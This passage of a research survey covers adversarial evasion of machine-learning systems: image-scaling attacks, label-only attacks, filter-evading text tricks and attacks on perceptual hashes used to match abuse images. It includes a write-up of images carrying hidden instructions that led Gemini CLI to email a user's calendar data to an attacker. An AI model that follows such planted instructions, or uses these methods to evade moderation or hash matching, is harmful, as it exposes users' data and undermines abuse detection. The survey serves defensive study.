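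Operators can also try to detect the attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detectors, one of which shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole scaled image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. An operator who chooses the scaling method carefully can apparently prevent the original attack, which is unusual for attacks on machine learning. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to scaling being simple enough to analyse completely, unlike a neural network.

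### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

These defenses assume the attacker wants to hide a whole second picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead hid an adversarial perturbation, which takes much smaller changes. They modified the label-only HopSkipJumpAttack to choose its random changes at the model's input size and then translate them into changes to the large image, concentrated on the pixels the scaling method uses.

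They tested it on 672×672 ImageNet photographs, which OpenCV's bilinear method shrank to 224×224 for a ResNet-50. They divided each L2 distance by the scaling ratio, because a change of a given size is less noticeable when spread over more pixels.

| Attack | Median distance after 10,000 queries | Success within distance 1.0, 10,000 queries | Success within distance 1.0, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
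| On the small image alone | 1.78 | 33% | 53% |
| On the large image, ignoring the scaling | 1.42 | 36% | 60% |
| On the large image, exploiting the scaling | 0.45 | 74% | 90% |
| Exploiting the scaling, against the median filter | 1.24 | 39% | 67% |

An attack that exploited the scaling achieved more with 10,000 queries than the standard attack did with 20,000. It worked even better with larger uploads. On a set of face photographs, enlarging the upload from 672 to 1,120 pixels a side raised the success rate after 10,000 queries from 60 to 90 percent, at a distance limit of 2.0.

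Gao and colleagues say they circumvented four of five defenses, including the median filter and three detectors. The median filter failed because an attacker can shift a median slightly by changing only a few pixels. If a window contains the values 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, raising the median from 100 to 200 requires changing three pixels, but raising it to 102 requires changing only one. The detectors failed because a faintly perturbed image is statistically similar to an ordinary one.

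"Circumvented" overstates the median filter result, because the filter removed most of the benefit of exploiting the scaling and left the attacker only somewhat better off than with an ordinary attack on the model. Only the random filter withstood the attack. Its output is, on average, the plain average of the window, which leaves no heavily weighted pixels to exploit. Area scaling computes that average directly, so it should also resist this attack. Neither the random filter nor area scaling would stop an ordinary adversarial example.

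The method also worked on Tencent's live image-analysis API. With 3,000 queries per image and a distance limit of 2.0, exploiting the scaling raised the success rate from 21.8 to 51.7 percent.

### When preprocessing gets in the attacker's way

Preprocessing can also hinder attackers who ignore it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran a standard label-only attack on a ResNet-18 and reached an average L2 distance of 3.7. Adding a step such as resizing or compression in front of the same model raised the distance to as much as 28.5. Tuning the attack and running it longer didn't close the gap.

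An attacker who ignores preprocessing wastes effort on changes that never reach the model. In the simplest case, a service crops a 256×256 image to its central 224×224 pixels, so changes to the border have no effect. An attack that spreads its changes evenly over the whole image should need an L2 distance about 14 percent larger than one confined to the center, since √(256²/224²) ≈ 1.14. Sitawarin and colleagues measured increases of 8 to 16 percent.

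The same reasoning explains the much larger effect of resizing. With nearest-neighbour scaling from 1024×1024 to 224×224, an evenly spread change should be 1024/224 ≈ 4.57 times as large as it needs to be. HopSkipJumpAttack's average distance rose by almost exactly that factor, from 3.6 to 16.5.

This seems to contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that scaling helps an attacker, but the two studies mostly differ in how they measure distance. Sitawarin and colleagues reported the raw L2 distance. If they had divided it by the scaling ratio, as Gao and colleagues did, an attacker who ignored the resizing would have done about as well as one who attacked the model alone, and an attacker who exploited the resizing would have done several times better. The divided distance is probably the better guide to how visible the change is.

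An attacker who knows the pipeline can often bypass it. For resizing, the attacker shrinks the image to the model's input size before starting. The service then has no resizing left to do, and the attacker can run any standard attack on the small image. At the end, the attacker needs the smallest change to the large original that makes it shrink to the finished small image. This is the problem that Xiao and colleagues solved, except that the target is now a slightly altered copy of the same picture. If M is the matrix that shrinks the image, x the large original, z its small version and z′ the small adversarial example, then the answer is

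$$x' = x + M^{+}(z'-z)$$

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a standard way to find the smallest solution when many exist. In the cropping test, this kind of bypass brought HopSkipJumpAttack's average distance back from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as with no preprocessing.

Rounding is harder to avoid. Attack algorithms usually treat brightness as a continuous quantity, but ordinary PNG and JPEG files store only whole steps. If an attack raises a value from 128 to 128.4, the saved file still contains 128 and the change disappears. A change of 0.6 becomes a full step. This interferes with every stage of a label-only attack:

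- Binary search can't locate the decision boundary more finely than the rounding allows.
- When the attacker estimates a direction from small random changes, the service classifies different changes from the ones the algorithm thinks it sent.
- The finished image lies just past the boundary, so rounding may push it back to the correct side.

The problem grows as the attack improves, because HopSkipJumpAttack's final changes can average as little as half a brightness step per value.

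Sitawarin and colleagues deal with rounding by applying it before sending the image. If the intended change to two values is (0.4, 1.3), the service receives (0, 1), so the attacker uses (0, 1) when estimating the direction. The estimate is then based on changes that reached the model. They use the same method for JPEG compression, using a smooth approximation of the compression step to map the estimate back to the original image.

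These attacks require knowing the preprocessing pipeline, which Sitawarin and colleagues also found a way to infer from the service's labels. For common preprocessing steps, this often took only a few hundred queries, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later image. With this knowledge, their attacks did as well against the full pipeline as against the model alone, and the weakest attack that accounted for preprocessing beat every attack that didn't.

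Fixed preprocessing therefore protects a service mainly from attackers who run published code unchanged. That may include many real attackers, but fixed preprocessing is no obstacle to one who is already prepared to send thousands of queries. Random noise differs because the attacker can't learn it once and plan around it.

### Hidden text in AI assistants

Image-scaling attacks became more serious once language models could read images and act on what they read. An assistant connected to a user's email or calendar may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Trail of Bits, a security company, combined the two attacks in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed written instructions when a production system shrank them.

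The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links apps. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, and the assistant followed the hidden text and emailed the user's calendar data to an attacker's address. It did this without showing the user the shrunken image or asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image even though the model received the small one. Trail of Bits reported no success rates for these demonstrations.

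The researchers first had to identify each system's scaling method, as Xiao and colleagues had done in 2019. They sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different methods distort in recognisable ways.

Google disputed that this was a vulnerability in its default configuration. According to AllMind AI, a site that summarises financial news, the company said the risk arose only if a user had manually disabled security safeguards. Trail of Bits had used Zapier's default configuration, which set Gemini CLI to approve every tool request automatically. Both accounts can be true, since Zapier's defaults aren't Gemini CLI's defaults. Google's reply addresses the calendar theft, which depended on automatic approval, but not the more basic problem that the model received a different picture from the one the user saw.

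Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the image that the model will receive. It considers choosing a less vulnerable scaling method an unreliable defense, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. They disagree partly because their goals differ. Area scaling makes it hard to conceal a hidden picture from a person, but a user might still miss a few words of faint text, and one successful instruction can be enough. Trail of Bits therefore puts most weight on requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an input can trigger a sensitive action.

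The same rule would cover other kinds of preprocessing. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a talk on this work at Black Hat Europe 2025, lists audio transformations and dithering (imitating missing colours with patterns of dots) as other ways to deliver hidden instructions.

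## Evading automated toxicity and text-moderation classifiers

Websites use text classifiers to find insults, threats and hate speech in comments, and many access these classifiers through an API. The best-known service is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), reports that the service was processing 500 million requests a day by 2021. Perspective was also a popular target for researchers. Most of the attacks below date from 2017 to 2021, and the services have changed since then, so these results don't show what works today.

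### From a comment to a decision

A website sends a comment to the Perspective API, which returns a score for each of several categories of harmful text. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures toxicity, Jigsaw's term for comments so rude or unreasonable that they would probably drive others out of the conversation. The website chooses a threshold and decides what happens to comments above it. A small blog may delete them automatically (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025, *Lost in Moderation*), while a larger site may send some or all comments to human moderators along with their scores. A platform can also hold a post temporarily, add a warning or stop recommending it. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation.

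Choosing the threshold involves some guesswork. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of comments with that score on an ordinary website are toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* also notes that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, an undocumented limit. Anyone who discovered this could have hidden an insult from the model by placing it after 501 harmless characters.

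Perspective's public demo showed the toxicity score of any phrase a visitor typed in. Someone who wanted to post an insult on a newspaper's site that used Perspective could therefore test different wordings in the demo first, without risking their account on the site.

Before the model scores a comment, the service splits it into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and converts each token to numbers. Older word-based systems replace any word missing from their vocabulary with a generic "unknown" token or drop it. Newer systems break an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, but the pieces may carry little of its meaning. Many attacks on text filters exploit this preprocessing, much as image-scaling attacks exploit resizing.

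An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but has to change text by whole characters or words. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) notes that adding 1 to the word "dog" is meaningless. The attacker therefore can't take small steps along a gradient, and the usual distances, L2 and L-infinity, don't apply. Researchers instead count edits or use another model to estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing. Counting edits can mislead because a single edit can change the meaning, as when deleting one letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you".

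The altered message must also make sense to its human reader. This constraint is fairly loose, because people read misspelled words easily and someone sending an insult needn't care whether it looks tidy.

### Misspellings and missing spaces

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine example phrases from Perspective's website and altered the offensive words by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, inserting a dot or putting spaces between letters. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91 percent to 2–20 percent. In a comment about climate change, changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered the score from 84 to 20 percent. A misspelling that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them and stop querying.

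A success rate can't be estimated from nine hand-picked phrases, and the same edits soon became less effective, presumably because Google had updated the model. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) retested the edited phrases a year later, and they scored between 38 and 94 percent.

Gröndahl and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on seven hate-speech classifiers rebuilt from published research. Two took short runs of characters as input and five took words. The researchers altered hateful texts automatically, for instance by swapping two letters in a word. They swapped letters near the middle because readers rely most on the first and last letters. They then tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are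 correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Change to the hateful text | Character-based models | Word-based models | Character-based, after adversarial training | Word-based, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 | – | – |
| Typos | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.71 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Extra spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.71 | 0.34–0.66 |
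| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.38–0.75 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 | 0.67 | 0.27–0.74 |

Removing the spaces from a comment defeats a word-based model because the whole comment becomes one unknown token. Adversarial training can't fix this, since it only teaches the model to recognise the particular joined-up comments in its training data. Character-based models work better because most of the short character sequences survive an edit. "Idiiot", for example, still contains "idi" and "iot" from "idiot".

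The comparison somewhat favors the character-based models, because both were trained on Wikipedia comments, which are longer than the tweets used to train all the word-based models. But the differences are large and have a simple explanation, so the advantage is probably real.

### Padding with harmless words

The last two rows of the table show a different weakness. A comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but a classifier weighs the whole text, so harmless words dilute the hateful ones. Spammers had already used this trick against email filters. Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 random words to the end of each text. Unlike the spelling attacks, this hurt character-based models about as much as word-based ones, because it left the hateful part intact and only reduced its share of the text. Training on padded examples reversed most of the effect.

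They then combined the two ideas by removing every space and adding the word "love". The F1 scores of all five word-based models fell to 0.01 or less. On Perspective, the nine phrases from the 2017 study had scored at least 0.88 in their original form. After the changes they scored at most 0.37, which Perspective labels as unlikely to be toxic.

Eight of the nine scores were between 0.35 and 0.37, close to the 0.34 that Hosseini and colleagues had found Perspective gave to most misspelled and random words. The model seems not to have recognized the words in the joined-up text, in which case "love" may have contributed very little.

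### Invisible and look-alike characters

The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look identical on most screens, but a computer stores them as different characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its number, contained 143,859 characters in 2021, including some that are invisible and some that control how text appears. In *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has four options:

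- Insert invisible characters.
- Replace letters with look-alikes, known as homoglyphs.
- Store the letters in the wrong order and add control characters that make the screen show them in the right one.
- Add extra letters, each followed by a backspace that removes it from the screen.

The attacker finds good positions for the changes by querying the model. In each of at most ten rounds, the search combines 32 candidate versions of a sentence to make new ones and keeps those that lower the score most. This should take a few hundred queries. Against IBM's open-source toxicity classifier, Boucher and colleagues altered 250 toxic Wikipedia comments with up to five changes each. Look-alike characters, reordering and backspaces reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75 percent. In one example, the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8 to 8.2 percent, although the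 sentence looked the same on screen. The same three methods worked on Perspective in a test with 50 sentences.

Pajola and Conti inserted invisible characters into the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets and found only a small effect on two toxicity classifiers. With an invisible character between every two letters, the median score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 on Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.86 on Microsoft's Content Moderator. A typical tweet would still have been over most thresholds. Other kinds of text service did worse, and 8 of the 12 that Pajola and Conti tested were strongly affected.

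Their tests on laboratory models suggest why. A word-based network misclassified 7 percent of negative tweets before the attack and 38 percent after it. A character-based network was unaffected because it ignored unknown characters, including the invisible ones used in the attack.

Hiding the scores may offer little protection against such attacks. Boucher and colleagues tested this on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their targeted attacks succeeded up to 80.0 percent of the time when the attacker could see scores and 79.6 percent when the attacker could see only labels.

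These tricks are well suited to real abuse because people can read the altered text with almost no extra effort. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that look-alike characters affected people only mildly or not at all. In 2018 the security company Avanan discovered phishing emails whose senders had put invisible characters inside web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

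### Synonyms chosen by querying the model

An attacker can also replace whole words instead of altering characters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, TextFooler, which needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights. It works because a classifier may depend heavily on a few words and respond differently to near-synonyms, depending on how they appeared in its training data.

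Suppose a shop holds back any review that its classifier scores above 0.5 for negativity, and "The film was dull and far too long" scores 0.91. The attacker first removes each word in turn and queries the result. Very common words such as "the" and "too" also get a query, but the attacker won't replace them, since that might spoil the grammar. The other four give these invented scores:

| Word removed | New score | Drop |
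|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| long | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| far | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "dull", the word whose removal lowered the score most. Replacing it with "tedious" gives 0.88, "dreary" 0.79 and "flat" 0.62. None of these scores is below the threshold, so the attacker keeps "flat", which has the lowest, and moves on to "long". Now "lengthy" gives 0.48 and "extended" 0.41. Both are below the threshold, so the attacker chooses "lengthy", which better preserves the meaning. The finished review is "The film was flat and far too lengthy". This took 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the removals and five for the replacements.

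TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for each word and keeps those that are the same part of speech and that another model judges to leave the sentence's meaning similar. Jin and colleagues tested it on BERT, a widely used language model at the time. On film reviews of about 20 words, it reduced accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent with an average of 166 queries. On reviews of about 215 words, it reduced accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent with an average of 1,134 queries. It changed 17 percent of the words in the short reviews but only 6 percent in the longer ones. An operator could look for such a long run of near-identical texts, as with images.

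Jin and colleagues tested their synonym attack on reviews, news and pairs of sentences, but not on abusive text. Replacing an insult with a polite synonym would not count as a success against a toxicity filter, because the message would no longer be insulting. The reported success rates therefore probably overstate how well the method could work against such a filter.

 

Even outside abuse detection, replacement words don't always preserve the original meaning. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90 percent for a later method but notes that some of its candidate words aren't synonyms.

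People also replace words by hand. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how Chinese activists on Weibo swapped censored keywords for words that sound the same. Readers understood the substitutes, but keyword-matching software missed them.

### What the defenses cost

The obvious defense against character tricks is normalization, which converts text to a standard form before the model receives it. The service can delete invisible characters, apply backspaces and put reordered text into the order that a reader sees. Look-alikes are harder to handle because the service needs a list of which Unicode characters stand for which letters, and Unicode has many characters. Boucher and colleagues tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters,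 reordering or backspaces, and most that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation quality of ordinary text by 6.2 percent because the software sometimes misread it.

Spell-checking helps against typos. In the experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues, it raised the character-based models' scores from 0.55–0.60 to 0.68, though one word-based model recovered from 0.23 to only 0.43. Character-based models can also ignore spaces, which defeats attacks that change the spacing and lowered the F1 score by at most 0.03.

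These defenses could cause more errors on dialect and on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. A spell-checker may change a dialect spelling into a different word. A reclaimed slur may differ from the hostile form by only a letter or two, so merging the spellings erases the difference. Neither Boucher's nor Gröndahl's group measured these errors.

*Lost in Moderation* examined a sample of harmless texts that five commercial services had flagged as hateful. Dialect accounted for 1 to 7 percent of these errors, depending on the service, and reclaimed language for up to 10 percent. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags dialect speakers' comments.

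Gröndahl and colleagues suggest reconsidering keyword filters, since adding harmless words to a message doesn't stop the filter from detecting a forbidden one. But such a filter would also flag people who quote a slur or object to it. Trained classifiers have a similar problem with ordinary identity terms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

An operator can also retrain the model on evasions collected from users. This keeps up with new slang and spellings, but it can change how the model scores other text. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When researchers rescored one test set with a later version, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. A website that kept its old threshold would have moderated some texts differently after the update.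 Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that when a model learns from users' feedback, attackers can submit false feedback to teach it that certain insults are harmless.

### Commercial services and language models since 2024

*Lost in Moderation*, the broadest recent audit, tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows its results on two datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit hate, while ToxiGen contains implicit hate, which avoids slurs and relies on stereotypes or insinuation.

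| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

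OpenAI's 33.2 percent figure may be a mistake. The audit also reports 70.3 percent accuracy on the same test, which would mean that the service missed about 54 percent of the hateful content.

Someone may be able to evade these services without an attack by rewording an insult as an insinuation, which takes no queries. Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate in ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, and 55 percent of the hate in a dataset of real posts with implicit hate. Unusual spellings accounted for at most 3 percent of the misses that the auditors examined, but this is weak evidence of robustness to misspelling, because most of the writers probably weren't trying to evade a filter.

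The services relied heavily on the names of groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless. When the auditors swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, the versions with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than those with the majority term. Relying on group names raises the scores of harmless texts that mention a group and lets hateful texts that avoid naming it go undetected.

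Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that customers who need to move will get no direct help. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) found serious shortcomings in the service after a 2022 update, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 attacks. That assessment seems too harsh for misspellings, which Perspective handled better by 2018, but more plausible for negation. In 2017, adding "not" to the nine toxic phrases left their scores at 65 to 84 percent, and in the 2024 audit negated statements still made up 5 percent of the texts Perspective wrongly flagged.

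Some websites are replacing Perspective with general-purpose language models. Users of the Perspective plugin for Discourse, which makes software for online communities, have received advice on Discourse's support forum to make this switch. One of them had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate, and another user recommended a newer version.

Language models should cope better with many of the older attacks because they have been trained on huge amounts of misspelled and informal text, but direct evidence is scarce. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognised many, but not all, look-alike characters. Gemini failed to identify a version of the digit 7 that people could read easily. The study altered exam questions rather than abusive comments, and it deliberately searched for characters that the models would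 fail to recognise, so it doesn't show how often a moderation system would fail. Attackers can also put a prompt injection in a comment to target the language model that moderates it.

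## Evading, colliding and inverting perceptual hashes

The classifiers in the previous sections judge content they have never seen before. To find images already identified as illegal or abusive, platforms use a simpler method. They compare each upload with a database of fingerprints called perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short string of numbers or bits that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the image. A cryptographic hash, the kind used to verify files, would miss these altered copies because changing a single pixel changes it completely.

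Many of these databases cover child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) gives platforms lists of hashes so that platforms can search for the images without storing or exchanging copies. US providers must examine suspected matches and report them to NCMEC, according to *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023). Providers often ban the users they report, even if the police later decide that the match was a mistake.

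An attacker may want a known image to evade matching, or may want a hash collision, in which a harmless image matches a forbidden one. Someone who obtains the hashes may also try to invert them, reconstructing roughly what the original images looked like.

### How PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash work

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009. More than 70 companies use it, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft never published the full design, but outsiders have reconstructed much of it. PhotoDNA shrinks the image to 26×26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. In each square, it measures how sharply the brightness changes in four directions. The hash is the resulting list of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The rule for comparing two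 hashes is also secret, so Prokos and colleagues added up the differences between corresponding numbers.

Facebook published the perceptual hash PDQ in 2019. PDQ blurs the image's brightness values, shrinks them to a 64×64 grid and describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. It keeps the strengths of 256 coarse patterns and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. If there were only four patterns, with strengths of 9, −2, 4 and −7, the median would be 1 and the hash would be 1010. Doubling the contrast would double every strength and the median, so the hash would stay the same. But a tiny change to the image can push a strength across the median if it was already close, and an attacker can look for a change that pushes many strengths across at once.

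Apple's NeuralHash, which the company announced in August 2021, uses a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it turns a 360×360 image into a list z of 128 numbers. Training gives edited copies of an image similar lists and different images dissimilar ones. Each of the hash's 96 bits then records which side of a fixed plane the list falls on:

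$$h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b_i \cdot z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here b is another fixed list of 128 numbers, different for each bit. Apple's system matched only identical hashes, whereas systems that use PhotoDNA or PDQ usually allow some difference.

### What the match threshold lets through

The usual rule for PDQ treats two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. For two random strings of bits, the probability of a match is

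$$2^{-256}\sum_{k=0}^{31}\binom{256}{k} \approx 2^{-123}$$

or about 1 in 10³⁷. No platform will ever make enough comparisons for such an accident to matter. But photographs aren't random strings, and two pictures of the same room may have similar hashes because they look similar. The calculation also says nothing about an attacker, who can keep adjusting an image until its hash lands in the right place.

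A wider threshold catches copies that have been edited more heavily but also produces more false matches. Prokos and colleagues used a threshold of 90 bits for PDQ because no two of 157 different test photographs differed by fewer than 92. That sample is too small to set a threshold for a real platform. Even random strings would fall within 90 bits of each other about once in a million comparisons, so a database of 10 million hashes would produce roughly ten false matches for every upload.

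Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured this tradeoff for the related task of finding an image's original in a registry so that a viewer can check where it came from. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match and the registry holds N images, an unrelated upload produces Np false matches on average. With 10 million images, p has to be about 1 in a billion to keep false matches to one per hundred uploads. At that rate, a platform that checks 100 million uploads a day would still get a million false matches daily.

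Their benchmark couldn't measure rates that low. At 1 false match in 10 million comparisons, PDQ recognised 49.5 percent of edited copies, though some of the edits were drastic, such as pasting the image into a screenshot. DINOv2-S, a neural network that describes images, recognised 61.2 percent at the same rate and 57.1 percent at 1 in 100 million. A 64-bit hash couldn't meet the stricter limit because unrelated images produced identical hashes too often.

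The definition of a false match had a larger effect. The registry contained product photographs, including the same design in different colours. When Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a match between two such versions as false, they had to tighten the threshold so much that PDQ recognised only 21.4 percent of edited copies. A moderator looking for abusive images might find matches with near-copies useful, but a service that certifies an image's origin can't accept them. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft's Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that fingerprints can't validate an image's origin with high confidence and recommend them mainly for manual forensic work.

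### Evasion

To evade a match, an attacker takes an image whose hash is in the database and makes a copy that looks the same but has a sufficiently different hash. This is easiest for someone who has the hash function's weights or code.

Struppek and colleagues had the weights of NeuralHash, so they could calculate which pixel changes would alter the hash. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 ImageNet photographs they tested, with hardly visible alterations. They counted a single changed bit as a success, which is reasonable for a system that requires identical hashes but not for one that tolerates 31 differing bits. Even when they required more than half the bits to change, the attack always worked, and the altered images still scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals on a standard scale where 1 means identical.

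Someone without the weights might be able to evade NeuralHash just by editing the image. In the same study, common edits changed about 1 to 37 percent of the hash's bits on average. For a 96-bit hash, 1 percent is about one bit, which is enough to break an exact match.

PhotoDNA and PDQ contain steps that prevent an attacker from calculating a gradient directly. Kazempourradi and colleagues replaced those steps in PDQ with smooth approximations so that they could calculate one. In a test on 100 product photographs, they evaded the match for 22 percent of images when each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, 56 percent when it could change by up to 4, and 97 percent when it could change by up to 8.

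Other attacks need only black-box access to the hash function. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested several hash functions, including PDQ, and evaded detection for more than 99.9 percent of images while preserving their content. Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA with HopSkipJumpAttack, using only whether two images matched. In the one example they showed, an altered photograph of a boat stayed fairly clear even at more than twice their chosen threshold for hash distance. They gave no success rate.

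Madden and colleagues dispute the view that these hashes are fragile. They argue that earlier studies set no realistic limits on the number of queries or the visible distortion, and paid too little attention to how much the hash has to change. Their own attacks used at most 5,000 queries per image, stayed within a distortion limit, and counted as successful only if they changed at least 30 percent of the hash's bits. The table compares their best results on 100 photographs with those of the other studies.

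| Study | Hash | Attacker's access | What counted as evasion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Weights | At least one bit changed | 100% |
| Jain and colleagues | Several, including PDQ | Black box | No match at the threshold | Over 99.9% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | Hashes, up to 5,000 queries | 30% of bits changed | 1% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | Hashes, up to 5,000 queries | 30% of bits changed | 28% |
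| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Hashes, up to 5,000 queries | 30% of bits changed | 92% |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | PDQ | Full design | No match at a strict threshold | 22–97% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Madden and colleagues set the threshold at 30 percent of PDQ's bits, or about 77, because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that. Under the usual rule, though, an image evades a match once 32 bits have changed, so their 1 percent figure probably understates the risk.

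Madden and colleagues' limit of 5,000 queries also makes sense only for an attacker who has to test images on a live platform. That attacker would learn at most whether an upload matched, whereas Madden and colleagues let theirs see every hash. Other attackers can run PDQ or PhotoDNA at home as often as they like, because PDQ's code is public and a program containing PhotoDNA has leaked. Madden and colleagues themselves report that an earlier attack on PDQ reached 73 percent under the same 30 percent rule with up to 8 million queries.

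The 92 percent figure for PhotoDNA has a different problem, because Madden and colleagues treated the 144 numbers as 1,152 bits and counted how many differed. Raising one number from 127 (01111111 in binary) to 128 (10000000) changes eight bits, but would barely affect a sum of numerical differences. The attack may therefore have moved PhotoDNA hashes less than the bit count suggests. Even so, a 92 percent success rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that all three hashes are notably robust.

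It also isn't clear how often an image that evades one hash evades another. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, describes evasion attacks as highly transferable. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that transfer depends on the hash. Perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, computed on three neural networks, evaded several other neural fingerprints but never PDQ. Newer attacks may narrow the difference between hashes. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ were slow because they changed individual pixels, while these hashes respond to larger regions. The paper's method adjusts the size of the regions it changes, and the paper reports that it works on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in fewer steps than earlier attacks.

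### Defending an existing hash against evasion

Madden and colleagues suggest flipping a random tenth of each hash's bits to confuse attackers who estimate gradients. This lowered the success rate of their best attack on PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 percent. But the flips leave little room for ordinary image edits, since in PDQ they use up about 26 of the 31 bits by which matching hashes can differ.

DualShield, which Sun, Kim and colleagues proposed in *Double Down on Defense* (August 2026), adds random noise to the images instead of the hashes. It combines two methods, neither of which requires retraining the hash function. The first, randomized smoothing, makes many slightly noisy copies of the upload and of the known image, compares them in pairs and takes the majority result. An attacker then has to alter the upload enough to change the results of most comparisons. The second, hardening, makes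 a small, calculated change to an image before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to push past the matching threshold.

The table gives the results for eight hashes. The attack success rates are averages over three L2 perturbation limits (40, 90 and 180). The white-box attackers knew about the defense.

| Hash | White-box evasion, before → after | Black-box evasion, before → after | Ordinary edits missed, before → after | Unrelated pairs matched, after |
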